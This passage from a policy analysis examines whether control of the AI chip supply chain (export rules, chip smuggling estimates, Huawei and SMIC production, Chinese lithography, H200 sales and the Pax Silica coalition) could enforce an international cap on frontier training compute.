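A second part of the rule requires a license for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The only exempt buyers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, and their exemption depends on monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption applies only to this country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a license to rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers.

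The rule also makes it harder for companies in countries that need a license to have their own chips made abroad. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless its designer can show otherwise, and the rule gives designers in those countries fewer ways to do so. This uses the chokepoints in fabrication and packaging to restrict buyers that try to avoid Nvidia by designing their own chips.

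The rule is limited as a model for an international agreement because it applies only to customers of certain nationalities. South Korea's or Saudi Arabia's national program could still rent any number of chips and train a model of any size. The rule also does not appear to cover data centers inside the United States, since it works through exports and transfers abroad. A supplier state could, however, adapt the method by requiring the same license for any customer from a country that had broken the agreement, or for any customer whose total rentals were large enough to exceed the cap.

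Such a rule would depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. The current rule requires data centers, foundries and chip exporters to check for direct or indirect ownership. A Chinese company could pass a careless check by renting through a front company, as a front company allegedly did for physical servers in the Super Micro case.

### Slower, dearer and still possible

Supporters of export controls reply that the controls can be useful even if some chips get through. Smuggled chips cost more, arrive unpredictably and come without the manufacturer's support, so relying on them slows a program down even if it doesn't stop it.

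Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. At the Super Micro price of about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, 290,000 would cost $5.1 billion from a lawful seller and between $7.7 billion and $10.3 billion from smugglers. The difference, $2.6 billion to $5.1 billion, is about as much as South Korea's government plans to put into its new frontier model. That would be a noticeable expense for a mid-sized country, but China's government or largest companies could afford it.

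The delay may be enough to keep American companies ahead of China's, because 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is a small number compared with what the largest American companies own. The delay is less likely to be enough to enforce a fixed cap, because a violator can exceed the cap without catching up with anyone.

The next table shows how long it would take to smuggle enough chips for a violation if smuggling fell from Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. It assumes, pessimistically, that one violator gets every smuggled chip and starts with none. The middle column is for a 100-day training run of 10^27 FLOP. The last column is for training a model as capable as one that now takes 10^27 FLOP, if better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months.

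| H100-equivalents smuggled each year | Time to collect 290,000 | Time to collect enough for the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| 480,000 (Epoch AI's estimate for 2025) | 7 months | 5 months |
| 120,000 (three quarters less) | 2 years 5 months | 11 months |
| 48,000 (nine tenths less) | 6 years | 17 months |

A ninefold or tenfold improvement in enforcement could therefore protect a high cap for years against a violator that started with no chips, but it would delay a particular ability by only about a year more than enforcement at the 2025 level. Smuggled chips also add to whatever a country already has, and China had lawfully acquired enough chips for the run without them.

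Better enforcement could probably reduce smuggling greatly, because governments have spent so little on it. BIS had about $191 million for all its work in fiscal 2025, including licensing. The servers in the Super Micro indictment alone were worth thirteen times as much. As of 2023, BIS had one export control officer posted abroad to cover Southeast Asia and Australia. The Department of Justice says that under the Trump administration it has charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, and that Commerce's penalties across all export cases are eighteen times those under Biden. Charges and fines may deter some companies, but they usually come long after the chips have left.

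More inspectors would help most against large schemes. Comparing Megaspeed's imports with the chips at its sites revealed that some were missing, and inspectors could make the same comparison at every large buyer in a high-risk country. Location checks could make these inspections cheaper. If a few companies account for nine tenths of diversion, auditing a few dozen buyers might stop most of it. But journalists and prosecutors notice big schemes most easily, so small schemes may account for a larger share of all diversion than of the diversion on Epoch AI's list. A dealer who sells 200 chips at a time would be much harder to find through these audits.

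Inspectors also need permission from the country where the chips are. American agents entered Megaspeed's premises with Singapore's police, and a government that wanted the data-center business could have refused to help. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. That threat is strong against a country that depends on American technology, but a supplier state has to be willing to carry it out against trading partners and allies. As more countries build their own models, chips could leak from more data centers and resellers, and police in more countries would have to cooperate.

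## Domestic chip industries as a second source of supply

Smugglers can only move chips that the existing suppliers have made. A country that makes its own AI chips could stop relying on those suppliers entirely, and several governments are trying to do so. How much independence they gain depends on which parts of production they can carry out domestically.

In a country with domestic design, companies can design an accelerator but rely on a foreign factory to make it. A country with domestic fabrication also makes the chips in its own plants. A country with domestic toolmaking also builds the machines for those plants and makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the chips need.

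Designing chips at home removes almost no foreign control if they are made abroad, because the foundry can refuse the order, as TSMC did with Huawei in 2020. A country that also makes its own chips can escape that control for a time. China made its 7-nanometer chips on ASML machines that Chinese companies stockpiled before export restrictions took effect, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. These immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines are older technology than EUV (extreme ultraviolet) and can print such fine patterns only by exposing each layer several times. Chinese companies can run them without anyone's permission but need servicing, spare parts and chemicals from abroad. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban the servicing of such machines at five Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026)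 notes that these machines produce every advanced chip China currently makes. Chinese plants are already preparing for a loss of servicing by using outside engineers and gray-market parts.

A country can permanently escape foreign control over its chip supply only by making its own chipmaking tools. But an agreement may need to last only a few years, and a country that can keep its imported tools running that long is independent enough to break it.

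### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei accounts for about four fifths of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or about 25 times Huawei's computing power.

Huawei's chips use memory from several sources. The table divides the 2026 total among them, using Epoch AI's figures for the number and speed of each chip model.

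| Output in 2026 | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, with slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Huawei, with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Huawei, with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 510,000 | 380,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 23 million |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese memory and whatever HBM it can smuggle. The slower Chinese memory is a poor substitute for foreign HBM in training. Huawei uses it in the Ascend 950PR, a chip meant for the part of running a model that needs the least memory bandwidth.

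Comparisons with Nvidia understate Huawei's importance, because breaking a fixed cap takes far fewer chips than leading in AI. China could break the highest proposed cap, 10^27 FLOP, while making only 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. A 100-day training run of that size needs 290,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei will make three times that many in 2026. If it could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it would need almost two and a half years at its 2026 rate to make enough. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output with Chinese HBM to reach about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, which would cut that time to less than four months.

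Other estimates for 2026 are much lower. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which argues for a complete ban on chip sales to China, quotes a September 2025 forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascends for 2025, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000. The firms' figures for 2026 differ mostly because they counted different chips. SemiAnalysis forecast a single model that needs HBM, while Epoch AI also counted 750,000 chips that don't need it and 320,000 of a newer model that does.

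Analysts also disagree about how fast an Ascend chip is compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at half an H100 in 8-bit calculations. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the H100 and the faster H200. The number format probably explains most of the difference, since the 950 runs twice as fast with 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia chips of the H100's generation don't support. Real performance can also fall short of the specifications. The Ascend 910C has about 80 percent of an H100's speed on paper, but DeepSeek's researchers got only 60 percent, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

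There are fewer figures for Huawei's Chinese competitors. Cambricon, the best known, is targeting 500,000 chips for 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*). If Huawei has four fifths of the total, all Chinese designers together will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

### Logic dies and memory

Huawei designed the Ascend 910C, China's best AI chip of 2025, but key components came from foreign companies. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei obtained the dies through a shell company, and The Decoder puts its stockpile of them at more than 2.9 million.

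The newer Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's Rubin uses. American Compass cites industry estimates that 30 to 50 percent of dies made in China work, compared with more than 90 percent at plants in the United States and allied countries.

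SMIC can probably make enough logic dies for Huawei's AI chips. Each Ascend 950 contains two dies of about 400 square millimeters, and roughly 140 such dies fit on a wafer. If only 30 percent work, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s expected in 2026 need about 51,000 wafers, before any losses in packaging. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, so SMIC could make the wafers for a year's supply of Ascend 950s in less than a month. Phone chips and other companies' AI chips compete for the same capacity, but logic dies no longer appear to be the main limit on production.

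Memory is a tighter limit. The main Chinese producer, CXMT, has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) (The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*). Hess (2026) reports in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that only 20 to 30 percent of its output worked in October 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that a month later no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who had made it. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 Ascend chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 may therefore be too high.

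CXMT has the money to expand. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17.8 billion, seven times as much as a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. In an optimistic case for all Chinese memory makers, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than Nvidia makes now, but enough for at least forty training runs of 10^27 FLOP every year.

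### Lithography

China bought 35 percent of its chipmaking equipment from Chinese companies in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. The share was above 40 percent for machines that etch or deposit material, but only 18 percent for lithography, and most of the Chinese lithography machines were for older chips or packaging. Tom's Hardware reports that a state-owned company plans to make about five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML delivers around 130 a year. The first Chinese machines are going to chipmakers for testing, and many of their critical parts still come from Japan.

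EUV is much further off. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. One obstacle is the power of the light source. ASML's production machines use about 600 watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a 15-watt prototype that a Shanghai startup showed in October 2026, and a group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts. Another obstacle is the optics, because nobody in China can yet match the mirrors that Zeiss makes for ASML.

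A country that can make a few working chips may still be years from large-scale production. ASML had an EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers sold the first chips made with EUV machines in 2019. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, AI Futures Project uses this history to estimate China's timeline. It judges that the Shenzhen machine resembles ASML's demonstration models of 2006 or 2008, which were 12 to 14 years away from large-scale production of 5-nanometer chips. Counting the same number of years from 2025 puts Chinese production at that level in 2037 to 2039, while counting from the start of serious Chinese work on EUV gives 2038 to 2044. The same methods put Chinese DUV machines good enough for 7-nanometer production in the mid-2030s. Experts interviewed by Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* also doubt that China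 will have a viable EUV machine within ten years.

I would not treat these dates as safe, and neither does AI Futures Project, which calls them a starting point.

Chinese engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked, can take apart the DUV machines they already own, and have AI systems to help with software and simulation, which ASML did not have in the 2000s. But Chinese companies hold less than 1 percent of the market for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography needs, even for older DUV processes. Japan would still have some control if Chinese machines ran on Japanese photoresist.

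### What Chinese developers have trained on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have trained most of their leading models on Nvidia hardware. American Compass reports that, as of 2025, only two of 22 notable Chinese models had allegedly been trained on Chinese chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but Epoch AI says they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software for programming its chips is years behind Nvidia's.

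The clearest exceptions are Huawei's own models. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes training a 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascends. By the estimate used earlier, that is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the level at which two of the treaty proposals would require a license. For a later, larger model, Pangu Ultra MoE, the company reported that its Ascends averaged 30 percent of their top speed. At that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days takes about 390,000 H100-equivalents instead of 290,000. Poor software means that a violation takes more Chinese chips, but in 2026 Huawei will still make more than twice as many as this run needs.

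### Other national chip projects

No other country outside the existing supply chain is as far along as China. The table shows how far five other places have got.

| Place | Example | Who makes the chip | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | AUM, a server processor from the state laboratory C-DAC | Designed for TSMC | Fabrication, memory and tools |
| Japan | Preferred Networks' AI accelerators | Samsung, under a 2024 agreement | HBM and EUV machines, even if Rapidus succeeds |
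| South Korea | Accelerators from Rebellions and FuriosaAI | Samsung and TSMC respectively | EUV machines and American equipment |
| European Union | Jotunn8, an accelerator from the French company VSORA | TSMC | Advanced fabrication and HBM |
| Gulf states | No comparable accelerator; they mostly buy American chips | TSMC, through American designers | Every stage |

India's first large chip plant, which Tata is building in Gujarat with a Taiwanese partner, will start with 28-nanometer chips, several generations too old for a frontier accelerator. The Gulf states' wealth has not yet given them an advanced chip industry. Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala owns most of GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that gave up developing 7-nanometer chips in 2018 because of the cost.

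These projects could put Japanese, South Korean and European accelerators on the market without adding an independent supplier. A supplier state that wanted to stop them could still act through the same foundries, memory makers and toolmakers. South Korea is a partial exception, for the reasons given earlier.

The allies could build a third supply chain if they worked together. Europe has ASML, South Korea has memory makers and an advanced foundry, and Japan makes photoresist and much of the other equipment. They would still need many years to replace American design software, several kinds of American machines and the light sources that ASML makes in San Diego. The effort would also require a joint decision by several governments that now rely on the United States for their defense.

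### One supplier bloc or two

As long as China depends on foreign chips, the other supplier states can in principle limit what it trains. Once China can make enough of its own, they need its consent to limit Chinese developers and to stop China from supplying others. China has already reached this point for a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Huawei's output in 2026 is enough to violate the cap, and Chinese companies also have more than a million H100-equivalents that they bought lawfully.

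An agreement then needs two supplier blocs, China and a group led by the United States, rather than twenty national programs. With the probabilities used earlier, the chance that at least one of three successive monopolies in the American-led bloc refuses an outsider's order is 0.999, and the chance that China refuses is 0.9. The chance that both blocs refuse is therefore about 0.9, compared with 0.12 for all twenty programs signing.

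A second supply chain controlled by Beijing removes most of the protection that comes from having several chokepoints. Three governments might each be able to stop an order in the American-led bloc, but if Beijing decides to sell, no other government can block the sale. The two blocs are also rivals, so each would have a reason to sell if it suspected the other of doing so.

Each bloc would also have to verify the other's production. Western governments can learn much about Nvidia's chips from TSMC's order books, but outside analysts are still guessing how many Ascend AI chips Huawei makes and where it gets its memory. A two-bloc agreement would need inspectors in Chinese plants, as Scher and colleagues propose.

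### Would China sell to countries that others refuse?

There is little sign so far that China is exporting AI chips in large numbers. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement a day later. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand older Ascends each but had not closed a deal. American pressure may have contributed to this. In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had warned companies that using Ascends anywhere in the world could violate American export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology.

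A simpler reason is that Huawei has few chips to spare. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted at its September 2026 conference that supply could not keep up with demand. Huawei's chairman says Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Exports therefore take chips away from Chinese developers who want them.

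An outsider that needed 290,000 H100-equivalents would have to persuade China to give up a third of Huawei's output for the year. The order would take about 570,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version with HBM, which is more of that model than Huawei will make in 2026. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, it would cost $11.5 billion, slightly more than buying the same computing power from smugglers.

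Lower caps are much easier to break this way. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days takes about 5,700 of these chips, which cost roughly $115 million. Even the 3,000 Ascends in Malaysia's withdrawn announcement would have been enough for a run several times larger than the lowest proposed cap, 10^24 FLOP. The shortage of Chinese chips therefore helps enforce only a high cap, and only until Chinese memory production catches up with Chinese demand.

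China has begun to develop the export laws of a supplier country. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain free to export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* reports that exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

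Farrell and Newman's conditions for using a chokepoint include suitable laws and an agency to apply them. The draft would give China both for AI, but it is weaker evidence that China would refuse chips to a country that broke an AI agreement, because it mainly concerns technology and would not necessarily cover an ordinary sale of finished accelerators. China could also use the same powers to keep its best methods from competitors or to pressure a government in a trade dispute.

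### Do export controls delay Chinese self-sufficiency?

How soon a second bloc becomes fully independent may depend on what the first bloc does now. Supporters of export controls believe the controls hold China back, while critics believe they push China to replace foreign suppliers sooner.

The best evidence that the controls delayed China comes from sources inside its EUV effort, who have no obvious reason to flatter American policy. They told Reuters that the controls had slowed progress toward self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Huawei's designs also suggest delay. The company put slower memory in half of its 2026 chips, apparently because it could not get enough HBM. SMIC has to use costly repeated exposures because it cannot buy EUV machines.

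Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese companies adapt to American export controls. Its examples are DeepSeek's efficient models and the advanced phone that Huawei released in 2023. Neither example shows that Chinese companies are independent of foreign suppliers, since DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips and SMIC made the phone's processor with ASML machines.

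Chinese purchases of chipmaking equipment are better evidence for the critics. Chinese chipmakers used to avoid domestic machines because foreign ones worked better and a failed machine can ruin many wafers. Once they could no longer count on foreign suppliers, they began to buy Chinese tools for etching, deposition and cleaning, which gave the toolmakers the revenue and factory experience they had lacked. Naura, the largest of these toolmakers, earned more than four times as much in the first nine months of 2025 as in all of 2020. CSET found that Chinese companies' share of the world market for dry etching machines rose by eight percentage points between 2019 and 2024.

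However, China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It founded its main lithography company in 2002 and announced the "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. Chinese state media now call the shift to domestic chips permanent. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, quotes industry observers who say domestic substitution will continue whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. These observers have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, lifting the controls would not delay China's chip industry much either.

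Both sides can be right about different stages of the supply chain. Controls seem to have sped up Chinese toolmaking where domestic companies were already close to a usable product, as in etching. In lithography and HBM, where domestic companies were far behind, China has lost years of output because it lost access to foreign products, and its companies have not yet produced a replacement. The size of either effect is uncertain because nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls.

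When supplier states refuse to sell Nvidia chips to China, Chinese buyers turn to Huawei and find the faults in its software. Withholding lithography machines, by contrast, limits how many chips Huawei can supply to those buyers. To slow the growth of a second bloc, supplier states should therefore sell China chips under agreed conditions but not the machines to make them. China has reason to refuse this arrangement, because it would leave the country dependent on suppliers that have cut it off before.

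## Whether supplier governments would enforce a common rule

Supplier governments have shown that they can keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from a buyer, but so far they have mostly done so to hold back a military or commercial rival. The argument's fifth premise requires them to refuse sales, sometimes to friendly countries, to enforce a shared safety limit, and to accept the same limit at home. No supplier state has publicly turned down a chip order because the buyer was planning too large a training run.

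### The H200 sales

A government with power over chip supplies can also use it for other purposes, such as bargaining over trade. The clearest recent case is American policy on Nvidia's H200, which computes about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. BIS used to presume it would deny licenses to sell such chips to China, but on January 15, 2026, it switched to case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and slower chips (Federal Register, 2026).

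Exporters must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. None of these conditions limits the size of a training run. BIS says they are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, which is a different aim from keeping everyone below a fixed cap. Once American customers had received 580,000 H200s, the volume limit would have let 290,000 go to China, enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

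The policy followed a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2025 and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The policy also raises money. The new review covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through America on their way to China, and importers pay a 25 percent US tariff on them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

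Beijing then delayed the shipments. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that more Chinese buyers had American licenses but had received almost no chips. China allowed the first limited deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. The United States allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but the companies had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17, it announced without explanation that it had stopped shipping them.

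AsiaOne also carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would mean only $4,000 per chip. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters or the count is too high. If the count is roughly right, the stock is twice what a training run of 10^27 FLOP needs. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington can no longer refuse to export these chips to China.

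Supporters of chip control can answer that the same episode shows how fast a government can change supply. BIS is exempt from the usual notice and comment period, so the January rule took effect the day it appeared. In ten months, sales went from almost nothing to billions of dollars and back to nothing. If Washington decided to enforce a cap, it would not need years to build new institutions first.

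But Washington could drop the cap just as quickly. Chatham House argues that Washington's reversals have already made planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. A statute would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses for advanced chip sales to China. Such a law would make the refusal to sell to China last longer, but it would not cover anyone else's training runs.

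China can also do economic harm to countries that refuse to supply it. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons need. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended those controls for a year. The United States suspended, also for a year, a rule that extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed ones. If an AI agreement relied on American licensing rules, the United States could suspend them in a similar deal.

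### Restraining the United States

Refusing chips to other countries does not restrain the country that refuses them, and the United States hosts most of the leading developers. If it holds 72 percent of a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, it has about 36 million. Running together at 40 percent of top speed, these could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 19 hours. Nobody could combine them all in practice, because competing companies own them and they are spread across many sites, but a shortage of chips will clearly not keep American developers below a cap.

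The United States could enforce a common rule on its own companies through domestic law. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and Congress can regulate them without any other government's agreement. Export law does little here because it applies to what leaves the country, so a cap on training compute would need a domestic statute. The nearest precedent is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP but set no limit on them. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

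Other members of an agreement would also want to check that American companies obeyed it. Under reciprocal inspection, foreign or international inspectors would have the same access to American data centers that American inspectors had elsewhere. The United States has accepted something similar for civilian nuclear plants. President Johnson offered in 1967 to open them to the IAEA, partly to answer complaints that inspections would burden only the countries without nuclear weapons. The United States gives the agency a list of eligible plants, which leaves out those with direct national security significance, and the agency chooses which plants on the list to inspect.

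An exemption of that kind would cause more trouble with chips. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take less than 1 percent of what 36 million chips can do in 100 days, so the United States would have to account for more than 99 percent of its computing time to show that it had not done one. It could not show this if it exempted a closed military site with 290,000 chips, because that site could do the whole run in 100 days.

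A more hopeful view is that chip control makes American restraint easier. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. A government does have less to fear from slowing down if it knows its rivals cannot catch up soon. However, the closest competitors of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are each other. As in the race model described earlier, what matters to the leader is its lead over the runner-up, which is probably American too, and a chip embargo on China does not change that lead. The buffer helps only if Congress or the companies decide to use it.

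### Could an ally refuse Washington?

If Washington would not restrain its own companies, another supplier state might try to do it by withholding something they need.

| Government | What it could withhold | When American supply would suffer | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Advanced wafers and packaging | Within about two months | It needs American arms and support against China |
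| South Korea | More than four fifths of HBM | Within months | American troops help defend it, and Micron is an American alternative |
| Japan | Photoresist and some chipmaking machines | Once American and Taiwanese plants use up their stocks | A defense treaty and American bases |
| Netherlands | EUV machines, parts and servicing | Gradually | NATO, and ASML's light sources come from San Diego |

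Taiwan could do the most damage by withholding chips, but it is also the supplier least free to do so. It has the legal tools to restrict exports. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its diplomatic office there, then suspended them within two days. It can also refuse Washington on economic questions. That October its chief trade negotiator rejected an American proposal to split chip production evenly between Taiwan and the United States. But cutting off American companies would endanger the military support that Taiwan's survival may depend on.

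South Korea and Japan are in a similar position, with somewhat more freedom to act. The Netherlands is probably the freest of the four, since it can ask for the European Union's backing and does not face an immediate military threat. But withholding its main product would take effect slowly, and Washington could stop ASML's production in return. Several of these governments acting together would be much harder to punish than one. Even then, they could only stop the American stock of chips from growing, and the chips already installed would still be far more than a violation needs.

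An ally would more plausibly stop helping the United States than impose an embargo on it. American controls on China depend on Dutch and Japanese cooperation. If the United States exceeded an agreed cap, the Dutch government could license more machines for Chinese plants, which would earn ASML money, whereas an embargo would cost it money. The threat would give the United States a reason to keep to the cap, although carrying it out would speed the growth of a second supplier bloc.

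### Dutch and Japanese controls

Export controls on chipmaking machines show how quickly supplier governments can coordinate when they mostly agree. The United States introduced its controls on October 7, 2022, and reached an understanding with two close allies, the Netherlands and Japan, the following January. Japan's controls, on 23 kinds of equipment, took effect on July 23, 2023, nine and a half months after the American ones. The Dutch controls, which covered ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, took effect on September 1, a delay of almost eleven months.

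Chinese companies used the time to buy machines. The Netherlands let ASML ship some of the newly controlled models until the end of 2023, then partly revoked a license just before the deadline. Older machines remained available for longer, and China accounted for 49 percent of ASML's system sales in each of the first two quarters of 2024. At the rate of algorithmic progress given earlier, a violator also needs only about two fifths as much computing power after an eleven-month delay as when the first supplier acted.

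The allies eventually adopted most of what Washington wanted, and the Netherlands later widened its controls twice. The allies and Washington have not fully agreed on servicing the machines that Chinese plants already own. When the Netherlands joined an American-led supply chain coalition in June 2026, the Dutch and American governments still disagreed over the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict such servicing (Martindale, 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*).

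### What Pax Silica's members have agreed to

That coalition, Pax Silica, is the nearest thing to an organization of chip suppliers. The United States started it in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 its founding declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan also takes part, so every government with direct power over a major stage of chip production now has some connection to the group.

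The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little. It calls cooperation important for enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each government free to choose its own. It contains no compute cap, common license or procedure for deciding whether a buyer has broken a rule. It mentions frontier models only as one part of the supply chain where members might form partnerships.

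Ten members went further on November 15, 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a common framework for identifying technologies that members should protect, such as those whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of national controls and propose five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of "super intelligence". The framework could help customs officers and licensing offices work from similar lists. But it targets theft and hostile control, so it would not cover a friendly country that trained too large a model.

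The United States, South Korea and Japan signed, along with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan did not, so the closer group lacks the governments that oversee the makers of EUV machines, their mirrors and most advanced wafers.

Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative despite listing the usual criticisms, that it is non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. There is a reasonable case for defending it here, because one determined government at a chokepoint can block an order even if the rest do nothing. Pax Silica also gives officials from the supplier states regular meetings, which would save time if their governments ever agreed on a cap. Unanimity does matter for supplying chips to countries that comply, but the members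 have promised only to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access.

### A cartel, or a guarantee?

Countries outside such a group may see it as a cartel that protects its members' lead, as China already does. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and objects that AI governance "cannot be defined and limited by a few countries". Beijing would probably object to any American-led group, but in this case there is evidence for its view. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the initiative's aim as competing with China over AI supply chains. If the same governments later announced a safety limit, outsiders would have trouble believing that safety was the reason.

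There is good evidence that friendly countries build their own models partly because they fear being cut off. Chatham House links the growth of national AI programs to American unpredictability and advises middle powers to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control. Japan's stated aim for its program and Abecassis and colleagues' case for building models at all reflect the same concern. However, this fear is harder to separate from national pride and the hope of new industries than the official explanations suggest.

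So far, governments seem to worry more about relying on foreign models than on foreign chips. South Korea placed a large order for Nvidia processors, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected to lose access to them. An agreement enforced through chips would change that calculation, because every buyer would see that its supply depended on its conduct, and perhaps on how others judged that conduct.

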